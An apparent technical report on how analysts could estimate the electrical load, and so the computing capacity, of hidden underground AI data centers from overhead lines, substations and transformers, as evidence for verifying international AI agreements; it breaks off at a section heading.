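# Power lines and substations as evidence of underground data centers

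## How electricity reaches a data center inside a mountain

A data center houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) can hold tens of thousands of specialized chips, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Nearly all data centers are above ground, but a few are underground, including Lefdal Mine, a former mine on the west coast of Norway that opened as a data center in 2017. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* reports that the site has 75 underground halls, 120,000 square meters of floor space and an eventual capacity of up to 200 megawatts (MW). The mine had 20 MW available at first, and 80 MW after the operator connected it to the regional 132-kilovolt network. In Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*, Mats Andersson of Lefdal says power supply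 limits what the mountain can hold more than space does.

That connection matters to outsiders because several proposed international agreements to restrict the most advanced AI development depend on finding computing sites that a country has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search to fail sooner than the other parts of enforcement as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite images, inspections and suppliers' records as ways to search. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied sites on the seabed and judged underground ones a likelier way to evade a treaty. Observers usually recognize a data center by its building and the cooling units around it. Those units have to stand outdoors because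 AI chips give off so much heat in so little space, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. A mountain hides the building and most of the units. Lefdal's heat leaves as warm water, some of it bound for a salmon farm a few miles away. The site still needs electricity, which at this scale normally comes through a high-voltage line.

### From the transmission line to the chip

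Transmission lines carry power over long distances at roughly 100 to several hundred kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts). The power is three-phase, meaning that three conductors carry alternating currents, each a third of a cycle behind the last. Each set of three conductors is called a circuit, and a pylon often carries two circuits. The line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, commonly between 10 and 35 kV. Breakers and switches at the substation, together called switchgear, can disconnect a failed line or transformer.

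At a mountain site, insulated medium-voltage cables would normally run from the substation through the portal, or tunnel entrance, to the halls. A second set of transformers near the computers lowers the voltage again. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) gives a typical step from 35 kV to 415 or 480 volts, while *EasyRider* (2026) starts from a 13.8 kV supply. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a converter with batteries that keeps the computers running through a short power failure. Distribution units split the power among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip reduce the voltage to about one volt.

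Some energy turns to heat at every stage. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the loss at 2–3% in medium- and low-voltage distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators. Together, these losses leave 77–85% of the electricity for the chips, not counting the electricity used for cooling. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes growing interest in shortening this chain by replacing the bulky transformers beside the halls with compact electronic converters that deliver direct current. These converters would save space near the computers, but they run on medium voltage, so the site would still need its high-voltage substation.

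Much of this equipment normally stands outside. The air around an overhead line's bare conductors insulates them cheaply, and the wind cools them. Open-air switchgear needs meters of clearance between live parts. Large transformers are heavy, shed heat and usually contain flammable oil, so utilities prefer to keep them away from other buildings and within reach of a heavy truck. Backup generators need fresh air and an exhaust. Epoch AI is a research group that catalogs AI data centers from satellite images. Its working notes, *Methodology*, list cooling equipment, generators and a substation as the three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories, and add that substations in China often sit inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

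Transformers usually stand outdoors, but Lefdal's operator put its new ones, in 30 MW modules, in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* quotes the company as saying this was to protect them from intruders and drones. An empty hillside beside a portal therefore does not rule out a large power supply.

### Megawatts, megavolt-amperes and the power formula

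A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used when one megawatt flows for an hour. Statistics for cities and countries usually come in MWh per year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average rate. Epoch AI does this for Seattle, whose 9 million MWh a year amount to about 1,000 MW. Lines and transformers must handle the rate at which a site uses electricity, so the equipment outside a mountain relates to megawatts rather than yearly totals.

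Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of voltage multiplied by current. Part of an alternating current can be out of step with the voltage. That part does no useful work but still heats the transformer, so the rating has to include it. The power factor is the share of the volt-amperes that does useful work. It is about 0.95 or higher for a modern data center, so a 100 MVA transformer can deliver about 95 MW to one.

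The power in a three-phase circuit follows from three quantities:

P = √3 × V × I × power factor

V is the voltage between any two of the conductors and I is the current in each. The formula includes √3 because the voltage between each conductor and the neutral point is V/√3, and three phases at V/√3 × I add up to √3 × V × I. At 132 kV and a power factor of 0.95, Lefdal's 80 MW would require about 370 amperes per conductor if a single circuit carried all of it. The same 80 MW would need about 3,500 amperes at 13.8 kV and about 100,000 at 480 volts.

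The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so moving 80 MW at 13.8 kV would lose about ninety times as much energy as moving it through the same wire at 132 kV. Designers therefore keep the voltage high for as much of the distance as they can, and a large site far from any power station almost always has a high-voltage line near it. An observer can calculate the maximum power a line can deliver from its voltage and the current its conductors can carry.

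### What the equipment could carry and what the site draws

That upper limit can be well above what the site uses. Installed capacity is the sum of the ratings of all the lines or transformers, while firm capacity is what remains after the largest one fails. A substation with three 30 MVA transformers has 90 MVA installed and 60 MVA firm, and an operator who wants to keep the computers running when a transformer fails will keep the load under 60 MVA. Reporting 90 MVA would therefore overstate the usable supply by half, and with two transformers the same mistake would double it. The limit may be lower still because, as Mughees and colleagues note, what a connection can deliver also depends on the transmission lines and power stations upstream.

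The load, meaning the power the site draws at a given moment, is lower still for most of the year. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 MW of capacity would then use between 526,000 and 701,000 MWh a year, compared with 876,000 MWh if it ran at full capacity all year.

Only part of the electricity reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by its IT power, the part that goes to the computing equipment. Cooling makes up much of the difference. Losses in distribution and in a central uninterruptible supply count as overhead, while losses inside the racks count as IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, one sixth of the electricity does not reach the racks. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in the United States in 2023, against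 1.43 for data centers in general. Electrical equipment has to be sized for the peak PUE, on the hottest day, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for the biggest technology companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The American chip designer NVIDIA has published a representative budget for a site that takes 100 MW from the grid. Facility overhead uses 20 MW, losses in the racks 10 MW, and failures, restarts and saving intermediate results another 10 MW, which leaves 60 MW for AI work.

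### How many megawatts a cluster needs

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They base this on an NVIDIA datasheet that lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight H100s, which is 1.275 kW per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000. The chips account for little more than half of this, since NVIDIA rates each at up to 700 watts, and the other parts of the server use the rest.

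The 130 MW figure excludes cooling and the network that joins the servers. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, which gives 145 MW here, close to the roughly 150 MW that Teague and colleagues report for servers and network together. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the data center draws 174 to 203 MW from the grid. Anyone who compares a substation's capacity with the 130 MW figure will therefore overestimate the computing it supplies by a third or more. Koopmanschap and Barten use an even rougher figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which falls between the power of the chips alone (7 MW) and that of their servers (13 MW).

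The chips of 2026 need less power for the same amount of computing. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips, and NVIDIA gives its maximum design power as 227 kW, or 3.15 kW per chip. According to NVIDIA, each chip performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, which makes it equivalent to 8.8 H100s. One H100-equivalent therefore takes 0.36 kW at the rack, down from 1.275 kW, and 100,000 of them fit into about 157 racks.

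| H100-equivalents | H100 servers only | H100 site, at the grid | Rubin racks only | Rubin site, at the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 17–20 MW | 3.6 MW | 4.9–5.7 MW |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 174–203 MW | 36 MW | 49–57 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 1,275 MW | 1,740–2,030 MW | 357 MW | 490–570 MW |

The site columns apply the factor of 1.14 for the network and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, with every server or rack at its maximum. They also assume eight-bit arithmetic, for which 100,000 H100-equivalents need 36 MW of racks. In the slower, more precise sixteen-bit format, a Rubin chip is worth only about four H100s, and the same number of H100-equivalents needs 78 MW. Much of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from faster but less precise arithmetic.

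How the operator manages power also affects how much computing a site can run. With H100s and a PUE of 1.2, a site that takes 100 MW from the grid runs about 57,000 H100-equivalents. With Rubin racks at full power, it runs about 205,000. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips, or about 354,000 H100-equivalents, for a 100 MW site whose software moves unused power between racks. That figure is a favorable case, based on an illustrative scenario of running finished models with a PUE of 1.1, and NVIDIA says that training leaves less room for moving power. The computing supported by 100 MW can therefore vary by a factor of about six, and an observer can't tell from a substation which chips it supplies.

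Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, their 130 MW would fall to about 32 MW in three years. Measured at the rack, performance per watt rose more slowly from the H100 to Rubin, by a factor of 3.6 in eight-bit arithmetic and 1.6 in sixteen-bit over about four years. Either way, a data center at a treaty limit fixed in H100-equivalents would need a smaller and less conspicuous power supply with each generation of chips. The leading sites are nevertheless using more power, because their owners add chips faster than efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the largest at 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and 1.4 million in 2026.

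### Three questions about a mountain with a power line

An observer who finds a high-voltage line ending at a mountainside has three things to establish, and the evidence for each is different.

Lines, switchgear and transformers are good evidence that someone planned to move many megawatts through a site, but they do not show whether the site consumes that power or generates it. Norway, for example, has many hydroelectric stations inside mountains, and their lines carry power out.

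The power formula and the transformer ratings give an upper limit on the site's load. Estimating the actual load requires assumptions about how much equipment is spare and how hard the site is running, and each assumption lowers the figure. If the site is a data center, dividing the load by its PUE gives the IT power, which is lower still.

Electrical equipment is least useful for determining whether a facility is used for computing, because a smelter or an ore mill can use the same transformers as a data center. A steady draw by day and night would point toward computers, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that refrigerated warehouses and continuous industrial processes also draw power steadily. A photograph of a substation also doesn't show how the load changes over time.

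## What an overhead line shows about the power it can carry

An image of a power line does not directly show its voltage or current, so an analyst infers the voltage from the size of the towers and insulators, counts the circuits, and estimates the current from the conductors and the weather. A mistake at any of these steps can change the estimated capacity by half or more.

### Reading the voltage

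Higher voltages require more air between the conductors and everything around them, so the towers are taller and the insulators, the strings of discs from which the conductors hang, are longer. Fingrid's *Identifying the voltage level*, a guide from Finland's grid operator, lists strings of about 1 meter with 6–8 discs at 110 kV, 2 meters with 10–12 discs at 220 kV, and 4 meters with 18–21 discs at 400 kV. The guide works because Finland's transmission lines use only those three voltages. OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, once offered its contributors a rule of one meter per 100 kV. Schmidt, Bhaduri and colleagues reject that rule in *Supervised Classification of Electric Power Transmission Line Nominal Voltage*. They point out that an insulator's rating depends on its design, material and configuration, so length alone is not enough to identify a line's voltage.

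The discs sit less than 20 centimeters apart, so counting them requires a photograph taken from the ground or a low-flying aircraft. With images from higher up, analysts have to rely mainly on the towers. Schmidt and colleagues tested how well that works on 56 lines in Minnesota with known voltages of 69, 115, 161, 230 or 345 kV. They picked seven random points on each line and measured nine features by hand in aerial images. They calculated tower height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, which they worked out from the date and time of each image. They then trained a classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple splits, on half of the lines and tested it on the other half. Over 30 random divisions of the lines, it classified an average of 62% of the points correctly. When they assigned each line the most common result among its seven points, an average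 of 70% of the lines were correct. Most of the errors were one voltage class too high or too low.

Tower height and the distance between towers were the best clues, followed by the spacing between conductors. The researchers could not measure that spacing at 42% of the points, where the conductors hung one above another. In Minnesota, 230 kV towers in the north differed in height from those in the middle of the state, so a rule learned in one region may fail in another. Height ranges for different voltages also overlap. According to CPUC, California's utility regulator, steel towers with two 220 kV circuits are 34–61 meters tall, and those with a single 500 kV circuit are 24–61 meters.

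Mistaking one voltage class for its neighbor changes the power estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, based on the line capacities that Britto, Spina and colleagues (2026) used in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data*. They modeled the grids of 48 American states from OpenStreetMap and had to assume a capacity for every line. For the five Minnesota voltages, they used 150, 250, 400, 600 and 1,000 MVA per circuit.

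### Circuits, bundles and cleared strips

Six conductors on a tower normally mean two circuits. The thin wires along the top protect the line from lightning and don't count toward the six. Above about 200 kV, a phase can be a bundle of several conductors held apart by short spacers. Bundling reduces electrical discharge into the air and lets the phase carry more current. In Minnesota, bundles were common at 345 kV, rare at 230 kV and absent at 69 and 115 kV, so they are also a clue to the voltage. Schmidt and colleagues could see whether a line had bundles but not how many conductors each bundle held.

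| Clue | What it helps to establish | Approximate image resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared strip through forest | Route, rough number of lines | 10 m |
| Tower spacing, and height from shadows | Voltage class | 1 m, with date and time for heights |
| Conductor spacing, circuits, presence of bundles | Voltage class, number of circuits | 0.3 m |
| Conductors per bundle, insulator discs | Current, voltage class | A few centimeters |

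Early spy satellites could often show only the strips cleared for power lines. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) traced two of these strips from a hydroelectric station toward the city of Ufa. Its analysts could say only that each line had one or two circuits, which alone leaves the capacity uncertain by a factor of two. A month later they corrected their map, which had marked a planned 220 kV line as 400 or 500 kV. Their list also includes a line intended for 500 kV that was reportedly running at 220 kV. Anyone who judged that line by its towers would have overestimated its power by a factor of 2.3 at the same current.

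The width of the cleared strip can help in counting the lines on a route. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a CIA analyst examined a balloon photograph of the forest near Sverdlovsk and concluded from the width of the clearing that the route probably held two 110 kV lines. The method depends on trees, and in Minnesota 73% of the sample points had no tree line to measure from.

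An analyst also has to establish that the line ends at the mountain. Utilities put a stronger "dead-end" tower, often with a wider base and heavier insulator strings, where a line terminates. According to CPUC, they also use these towers at sharp turns, at major river and valley crossings, and at intervals along straight stretches. A dead-end tower beside a portal is good evidence that the line ends there only if no conductors continue beyond it.

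### The thermal limit

Current heats a conductor, and the metal expands, so the line sags toward the ground. CIGRE's *Forecasting Dynamic Thermal Line Ratings*, from an international association of grid engineers, adds that heat weakens the aluminum strands and ages the connectors. A line's thermal rating is the current at which the conductor reaches the highest temperature its owner allows. Most American utilities calculate it with a standard called IEEE 738, according to *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026). The standard balances the heat entering each meter of conductor against the heat leaving it:

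q_c + q_r = q_s + I²R

Here q_c is the heat that the air carries away, q_r the heat the conductor radiates, q_s the heat it absorbs from the sun, and I²R the heat from the current I in a conductor with resistance R. Solving for the current gives the rating:

I = √((q_c + q_r − q_s) / R)

Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738*, applied this to Drake, a common conductor 28 millimeters thick, with a limit of 100 °C. With their values for full sun, air at 40 °C and a light crosswind of 0.61 meters per second, the air removes about 82 watts per meter, radiation removes 39 and the sun adds 22. The resistance at 100 °C is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ ohms per meter, so the rating is roughly 1,030 amperes. In a crosswind of 3 meters per second, the air removes about 200 watts per meter and the rating rises to about 1,520 amperes.

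Wind affects a line's capacity much more than air temperature does. In Singh and colleagues' calculations, cooling still air from 50 to 15 °C added about 300 amperes, while a wind of 15 meters per second at 15 °C added more than 1,800 compared with still air. *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023) finds that a strong, cold crosswind can raise a line's capacity to four or five times its value at 40 °C in a light wind. The owner's limit on the conductor's temperature also makes a large difference, and it can't be seen in images. In an example from CIGRE, a conductor can carry 750 amperes with a limit of 75 °C and 1,270 amperes with a limit of 125 °C in the same weather.

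Owners have traditionally given each line a fixed (static) rating that assumes hot, sunny and nearly windless weather. *Wind Variability and Its Effect on Transmission Line Capacity Estimation* (2025) notes that this rating is well below the line's real capacity most of the time, and that the worst-cooled span limits the whole line. American rules now require ratings that change with air temperature. ACORE's *AAR and DLR Report* (2026), from a renewable energy association, says these often add 5–15% to capacity, and that ratings which also account for wind often add 10–40% or more.

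A line can therefore carry more power than its static rating implies, especially in cold, windy mountains. But a data center that runs day and night can rely only on what the line can carry in the worst hours, unless it is willing to reduce its load then. The static rating is still a sensible starting point for estimating a continuous supply, with a margin added if the owner may be monitoring the weather along the line.

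### Why long lines carry less

A long line reaches its practical limit before it overheats. Its magnetic field, which grows with the current, absorbs reactive power, the part of the volt-amperes that does no useful work. Its electric field, which depends on the voltage, supplies reactive power. The two effects cancel at a load called the surge impedance loading:

Surge impedance loading = V² / Z

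Z is the surge impedance, which depends on the size and spacing of the conductors. Iowa State University lecture notes give a typical value of 400 ohms for an overhead line and lower values for lines with large conductor bundles. At 220 kV and 400 ohms, the surge impedance loading is 121 MW. Above that load, the voltage tends to fall along the line, and the alternating voltages at the two ends move further out of step. Both effects increase with the length of the line, and eventually the line can no longer operate stably.

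The St. Clair curve, which the American engineer H. P. St. Clair published in 1953, shows how much load a line of a given length can carry, as a multiple of its surge impedance loading. The multiple is about three at 50 miles (80 km) and about one at 300 miles (480 km). According to University of Utah lecture notes, a 230 kV line can carry 420 MW over 50 miles and 140 MW over 300 miles.

For a 220 kV circuit, three times the surge impedance loading is 363 MW. If its conductors can carry 800 amperes, they reach their thermal limit first, at about 290 MW. A spur from a nearby substation to a portal is usually much shorter than 50 miles, so the thermal limit determines how much it can carry. But the power available to the site also depends on its distance from a strong part of the grid. If the spur connects to the end of a 300-mile line, the site gets only about 121 MW per circuit, however thick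 the spur's conductors are, unless the utility installs equipment to support the voltage.

### A 220 kV line to a 150 MW site

Suppose that a short line with two 220 kV circuits ends at a portal, and that each circuit can carry 800 amperes. The power formula gives:

√3 × 220 kV × 800 A = 305 MVA per circuit

The installed capacity is 610 MVA, and the firm capacity, with one circuit out of service, is 305 MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, these are 579 MW and 290 MW. A site that draws 150 MW, or 158 MVA, uses about a quarter of the visible installed capacity and about half of the firm capacity. An analyst who mistook the installed capacity for the load would estimate that the site has nearly four times as much computing as it does.

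The 800-ampere figure is an assumption. *Modelling the high-voltage grid using open data for Europe and beyond* (Xiong, Fioriti and colleagues, 2024) assumes two conductors per phase at 220 kV and 1,290 amperes per phase, which gives 492 MVA for one circuit and 983 MVA for two. Britto and colleagues assume 600 MVA at 230 kV, which looks too high for the single Drake conductor per phase they list. That conductor would have to carry about 1,500 amperes, which by the heat balance above would take a crosswind of about 3 meters per second on a hot day. In a light wind on the same day, the circuit would carry only about 410 MVA.

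The allowance for failures also depends on the network around the line. Xiong and colleagues multiply a line's capacity by 0.7 to leave room for the loss of a circuit. That suits a network in which power can take other routes, but a site fed by only one double-circuit line loses half its supply when a circuit fails. A collapsed pylon would take out both circuits, so an operator who can't tolerate an outage may want another line on a separate route, and an analyst should look for one.

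Redundancy is one reason lines have more capacity than their loads need. Standard voltages are another, because a customer who needs slightly more power than one voltage can deliver has to take the next one up. Lines also last for decades, and their owners build for expected growth, which at Lefdal could be tenfold. Thicker conductors waste less energy, so an owner may choose them even when thinner ones would be safe.

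In the Virginia model by Britto and colleagues, the median connection carried 5.2% of its capacity on a July afternoon, and two connections reached their limit. The exact percentage is unreliable because the model distributes demand by population rather than by the real locations of factories and data centers, and its capacity ratings are rough. The result still illustrates that a line can be nearly idle for ordinary reasons.

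### When a line also gives a floor

An analyst can sometimes use a line to estimate the minimum load its builder planned for, though not the load today. The analyst has to know that the line serves a single customer, that it brings power in rather than out, and that a lower voltage was available. At 800 amperes, a 110 kV circuit carries 152 MVA, or 145 MW. Two such circuits could therefore supply any load up to 145 MW even with one out of service. If the builder had a suitable 110 kV network nearby but built a 220 kV line, the planned load was probably above 145 MW.

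The inference fails if the 220 kV grid was the only one within reach, or if the line dates from an earlier mine or smelter. A new circuit beside an old one is better evidence, because somebody evidently wanted more power or a more secure supply than the existing line provided.

Often a line can only point to a place that deserves another look. In 1961 the American analysts studying the Urals saw two probable 110 kV lines enter a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti. They had slight evidence of a chemical industry there, but their maps showed nothing that would need such a supply. They suggested that the power might serve some purpose missing from their sources, but did not estimate the load.

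### Line maps and automated detection

Public maps already show many high-voltage lines. Xiong and colleagues compared OpenStreetMap with official European statistics for lines of 220 kV and above and found a correlation of 0.998 between the total circuit lengths in each country. National totals can hide local errors, so a local comparison is more relevant to an analyst interested in one mountain. When the researchers checked the map against the published grid model of 50Hertz, a German operator, the electrical properties they had calculated were close for 79% of the data. Much of the rest did not match because the two sources disagreed on the number of parallel circuits, typically by a factor of two.

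Coverage of the United States is patchier. Britto and colleagues report that 15–30% of the lines have no voltage label and that only about 19% have a circuit count, although 88% have a conductor count. The map contains about half of the expected length of 765 kV lines and very few lines below 69 kV. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022) reports more generally that data are often available for high-voltage lines and often missing for lower-voltage ones.

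The gap in public maps at low voltages matters more as chips improve. A 35 kV circuit at 800 amperes can carry about 46 MW over a short distance, close to the 49–57 MW that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs if it uses NVIDIA's current racks. The line supplying a site of that size might therefore not be on any public map.

Cleaning the map data can also remove the lines that a search is meant to find. In Virginia, Britto and colleagues assembled 1,644 circuits and kept the 875 that joined two mapped facilities. Of the circuits they dropped, 441 connected to a mapped facility at only one end. Most of these are probably mapping errors, as the researchers assume, but a real spur to an undeclared site would look the same. A search should start with the raw map data and check the unconnected ends against images.

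Where no map exists, software can look for power lines in overhead images. *GridTracer* (2021) tested a program that finds towers and connects them into lines, using images of Arizona, Kansas and New Zealand. When the program was trained on images from the same regions as the test images, it averaged 0.61 out of a perfect 1 for detecting towers. The lines it drew overlapped the real ones on 46.7% of the area covered by either. In regions absent from its training, the tower score fell to 0.09 and the overlap to 11.9%.

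The test included small local power lines, which are harder to see than high-voltage pylons, and image recognition has improved greatly since 2021. The drop in performance between regions is still a concern for treaty verification, because most training images would come from countries with well-mapped grids, while the undeclared line might be in a country with different towers and terrain. Before relying on such a program, inspectors would have to measure how many known lines it misses in the country they are searching.

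## What a substation shows about the load behind it

The transformers at the end of a line set a second upper limit on the load, often lower than the line's. The double-circuit 220 kV line in the earlier example could carry 610 MVA, but if it ends at three 100 MVA transformers, the site can't draw much more than 300 MVA for long. The substation also gives clues about who uses the power and whether the owner plans to expand.

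### The parts of a substation

An American substation usually looks like a flat gray lot filled with steel frames, metal bars and boxes. An analyst can recognize these features at a resolution of 50 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Each circuit enters through its own bay, a strip of the yard with a circuit breaker, switches that isolate equipment for maintenance, and a steel frame (gantry) that holds the conductors. Counting the bays gives the number of circuits, including any that arrive by underground cable and have no pylon. The bays connect to busbars, long metal tubes or wires that join the circuits. Some yards have two sets of busbars, or more breakers than circuits, so that the operator can repair one part without cutting off the customer. The extra equipment suggests that outages are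 expensive for the customer, but it doesn't increase the power the site can draw.

Breakers are a poor guide to power because manufacturers build them in a few standard sizes, usually well above the normal current. This mattered to Charles Reeves, the CIA analyst in Lowenhaupt's account, when he studied a magazine photograph of the control board for the Urals grid. If the dots on the substation panels had stood for transformers, he could have estimated the power flowing through each substation within narrow limits. He decided that they stood for switches, so he worked from the lines and power stations instead. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane later confirmed that the dots were switches.

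A power transformer is a steel tank filled with oil. Insulated terminals called bushings stick out of the top, and radiators stand along the sides or in separate banks. Many yards have concrete walls between the transformers. Wikipedia's *Substation* shows an Australian substation where walls keep a fire in one of three 220/66 kV transformers from damaging the others. A yard with no transformers is a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage. A switchyard beside a portal could mean the transformers are inside the mountain, as they are at Lefdal.

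Shunt reactors look like transformers, since both are oil-filled tanks with radiators, but they only absorb reactive power. *Technische Kompensationsdrosselspulen-Daten*, a data sheet in the planning file for a substation at Ganderkesee in northern Germany, specifies a reactor rated at 120 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). An analyst who mistook it for a transformer would overestimate the site's usable capacity by more than 100 MVA. In a sharp enough image, an analyst can tell the two apart because a reactor has bushings for only one voltage and no outgoing side.

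Capacitor banks, which are racks of small metal cans, supply reactive power. A 150 MW load needs about 49 MVAr at a power factor of 0.95 and about 113 MVAr at 0.8. A modern data center has a high power factor, so it needs little reactive power from capacitors. A large bank is more typical of a plant with big motors or furnaces, though it could also mean that the utility is supporting the voltage at the end of a long line.

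Medium-voltage feeders carry power from the transformers to its users. If each feeder carries 600 amperes, a 150 MW site needs about five feeders at 33 kV or about eleven at 13.8 kV. Counting the feeders would give an estimate of the load that doesn't depend on the transformers, but feeders usually run in trenches, so the analyst needs an image from the weeks when the trenches were open.

### Estimating a transformer's rating from its size

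A transformer's voltage depends on the cross-section of its iron core, and its current on the cross-section of its copper windings. Both areas grow with the square of the transformer's length. For transformers of similar design, the rating S therefore grows roughly with the fourth power of the length L:

S ∝ L⁴

A transformer's size is an imprecise guide to its rating. Doubling the rating makes a transformer only 19% longer, and an analyst who overestimates the length by 10% will overestimate the rating by 46%.

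The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) gives approximate dimensions for several transformer sizes. The smallest, a 75 MVA unit, is 7.6 meters long and 4.9 meters wide. By the fourth-power rule, a 50 MVA unit would be about 6.9 meters long and a 100 MVA unit about 8.2 meters. The 1.3-meter difference is less than three pixels at 50-centimeter resolution.

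The rule works only within one type of transformer, as the three 300 MVA units below illustrate.

| Transformer | Rating | Length × width × height | Ground area | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115–13.8 kV | 75 MVA | 7.6 × 4.9 × 6.1 m | 37 m² | 100 t |
| 34.5 kV, for a furnace, water-cooled | 90 MVA | 5.6 × 4.5 × 6.1 m | 25 m² | 117 t |
| 230–115 kV | 300 MVA | 8.2 × 6.4 × 7.6 m | 53 m² | 154 t |
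| 345–13.8 kV | 300 MVA | 12.2 × 6.4 × 8.2 m | 78 m² | 168 t |
| 400–120 kV, with separate radiator banks | 300 MVA | about 25.5 × 8.6 × 11.5 m | 219 m² | up to 500 t |

The furnace transformer row comes from a listing by TDI Group, an equipment dealer. The last row combines ABB's *Massbild* (2017), an outline drawing, with the weight in *Technische Transformator-Daten*, a data sheet. Both documents are in the Ganderkesee file. The other three rows come from the Department of Energy.

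The two American 300 MVA units differ in size because the smaller one is probably an autotransformer, in which the two voltages share part of a winding. At 230–115 kV, sharing cuts the core and copper needed by about half. Autotransformers are common between two transmission voltages, but a data center that steps straight down to medium voltage would use the ordinary, bulkier kind. The German unit looks much bigger mainly because its radiators stand in banks at either end of the tank. The furnace transformer is compact because it is water-cooled and needs no radiators.

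Cooling also changes the rating of a given tank. Oil circulates through the radiators on its own at low loads. As the load rises, fans and then pumps remove more heat, so manufacturers often quote a rating for each stage. A specification by DFCCIL, an Indian freight railway company, describes a unit that carries 60 MVA with natural cooling, 84 MVA with fans and 100 MVA with fans and pumps. The manufacturer Prolec GE lists similar units of 69/92/116 MVA at 138 kV and 126/168/211 MVA at 345 kV. In each case the highest rating is about 1.7 times the lowest.

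A sharp image may show a transformer's fans, but its pumps are harder to see because they are small and sit in the pipework. The German transformer has two pumps and no fans. Its nominal rating is 300 MVA, but at an air temperature of 40 °C it can carry 180 MVA continuously with the pumps off and 380 MVA with both running. An analyst who saw no fans and assumed natural cooling would put its capacity at less than half the true figure.

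The voltage can narrow the range of possible transformer ratings because utilities prefer standard sizes. India's Central Electricity Authority asks utilities to buy ratings outside its standard list only in special circumstances. The list includes 80 MVA for 220/33 kV, 160 MVA for 220/66 kV, and 315 and 500 MVA for three-phase 400/220 kV units. In Britain, National Grid specifies 30, 45, 60 or 90 MVA for 132/66 kV, so the rating could still vary threefold if only the voltage is known. Under the fourth-power rule, a 60 MVA transformer is only 7% longer than a 45 MVA one.

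A private customer doesn't have to choose from a utility's list of transformers. The Department of Energy describes large transformers as custom-built, with only about 1.3 made to each design, so an analyst can't look up a tank's rating in a catalog. If the analyst can compare the tank with a known transformer of the same type nearby, a one-pixel error on an 8.2-meter tank changes the estimated rating by about a quarter. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to allow for a factor of two in either direction, because the transformer's type and cooling are uncertain.

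### Three 100 MVA transformers and a 150 MW load

Suppose a substation has three transformers rated at 100 MVA each, and an analyst has identified them correctly. The installed capacity is 300 MVA, and the firm capacity, with one transformer out of service, is 200 MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, a 150 MW load is 158 MVA, which is 53% of the installed capacity and 79% of the firm capacity. If the analyst assumed the site used all the installed capacity, the estimate would be 285 MW, almost twice the true load. Using the firm capacity would give 190 MW, which is 27% too high. If 150 MW is the site's capacity and it draws 60–80% of that, which Epoch AI considers typical, the average load is 90–120 MW.

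Firm capacity is therefore the better starting point for estimating the load, provided the operator insists on being able to run with a transformer out of service. An operator willing to shut down some computers during a failure could load all three 100 MVA units fully and run nearly 285 MW.

Misjudging the cooling can also make the calculation wrong. If the three transformers were the Indian type and the analyst counted only their naturally cooled rating of 60 MVA each, the firm capacity would appear to be 120 MVA, and a 150 MW load would look too large for the substation.

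Three tanks can also be a single transformer, with one tank for each phase. Utilities may use this arrangement for very large ratings, or where a road or tunnel can't take a heavy load. The Indian list includes 105 MVA single-phase units, three of which make up a 315 MVA bank. That is close to the capacity of three separate 100 MVA transformers, but if one tank fails, the whole bank stops until the operator connects a spare. The bushings help distinguish the two arrangements, since a three-phase tank has three high-voltage bushings for its line conductors and a single-phase tank normally has one.

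### Estimating capacity from the size of the yard

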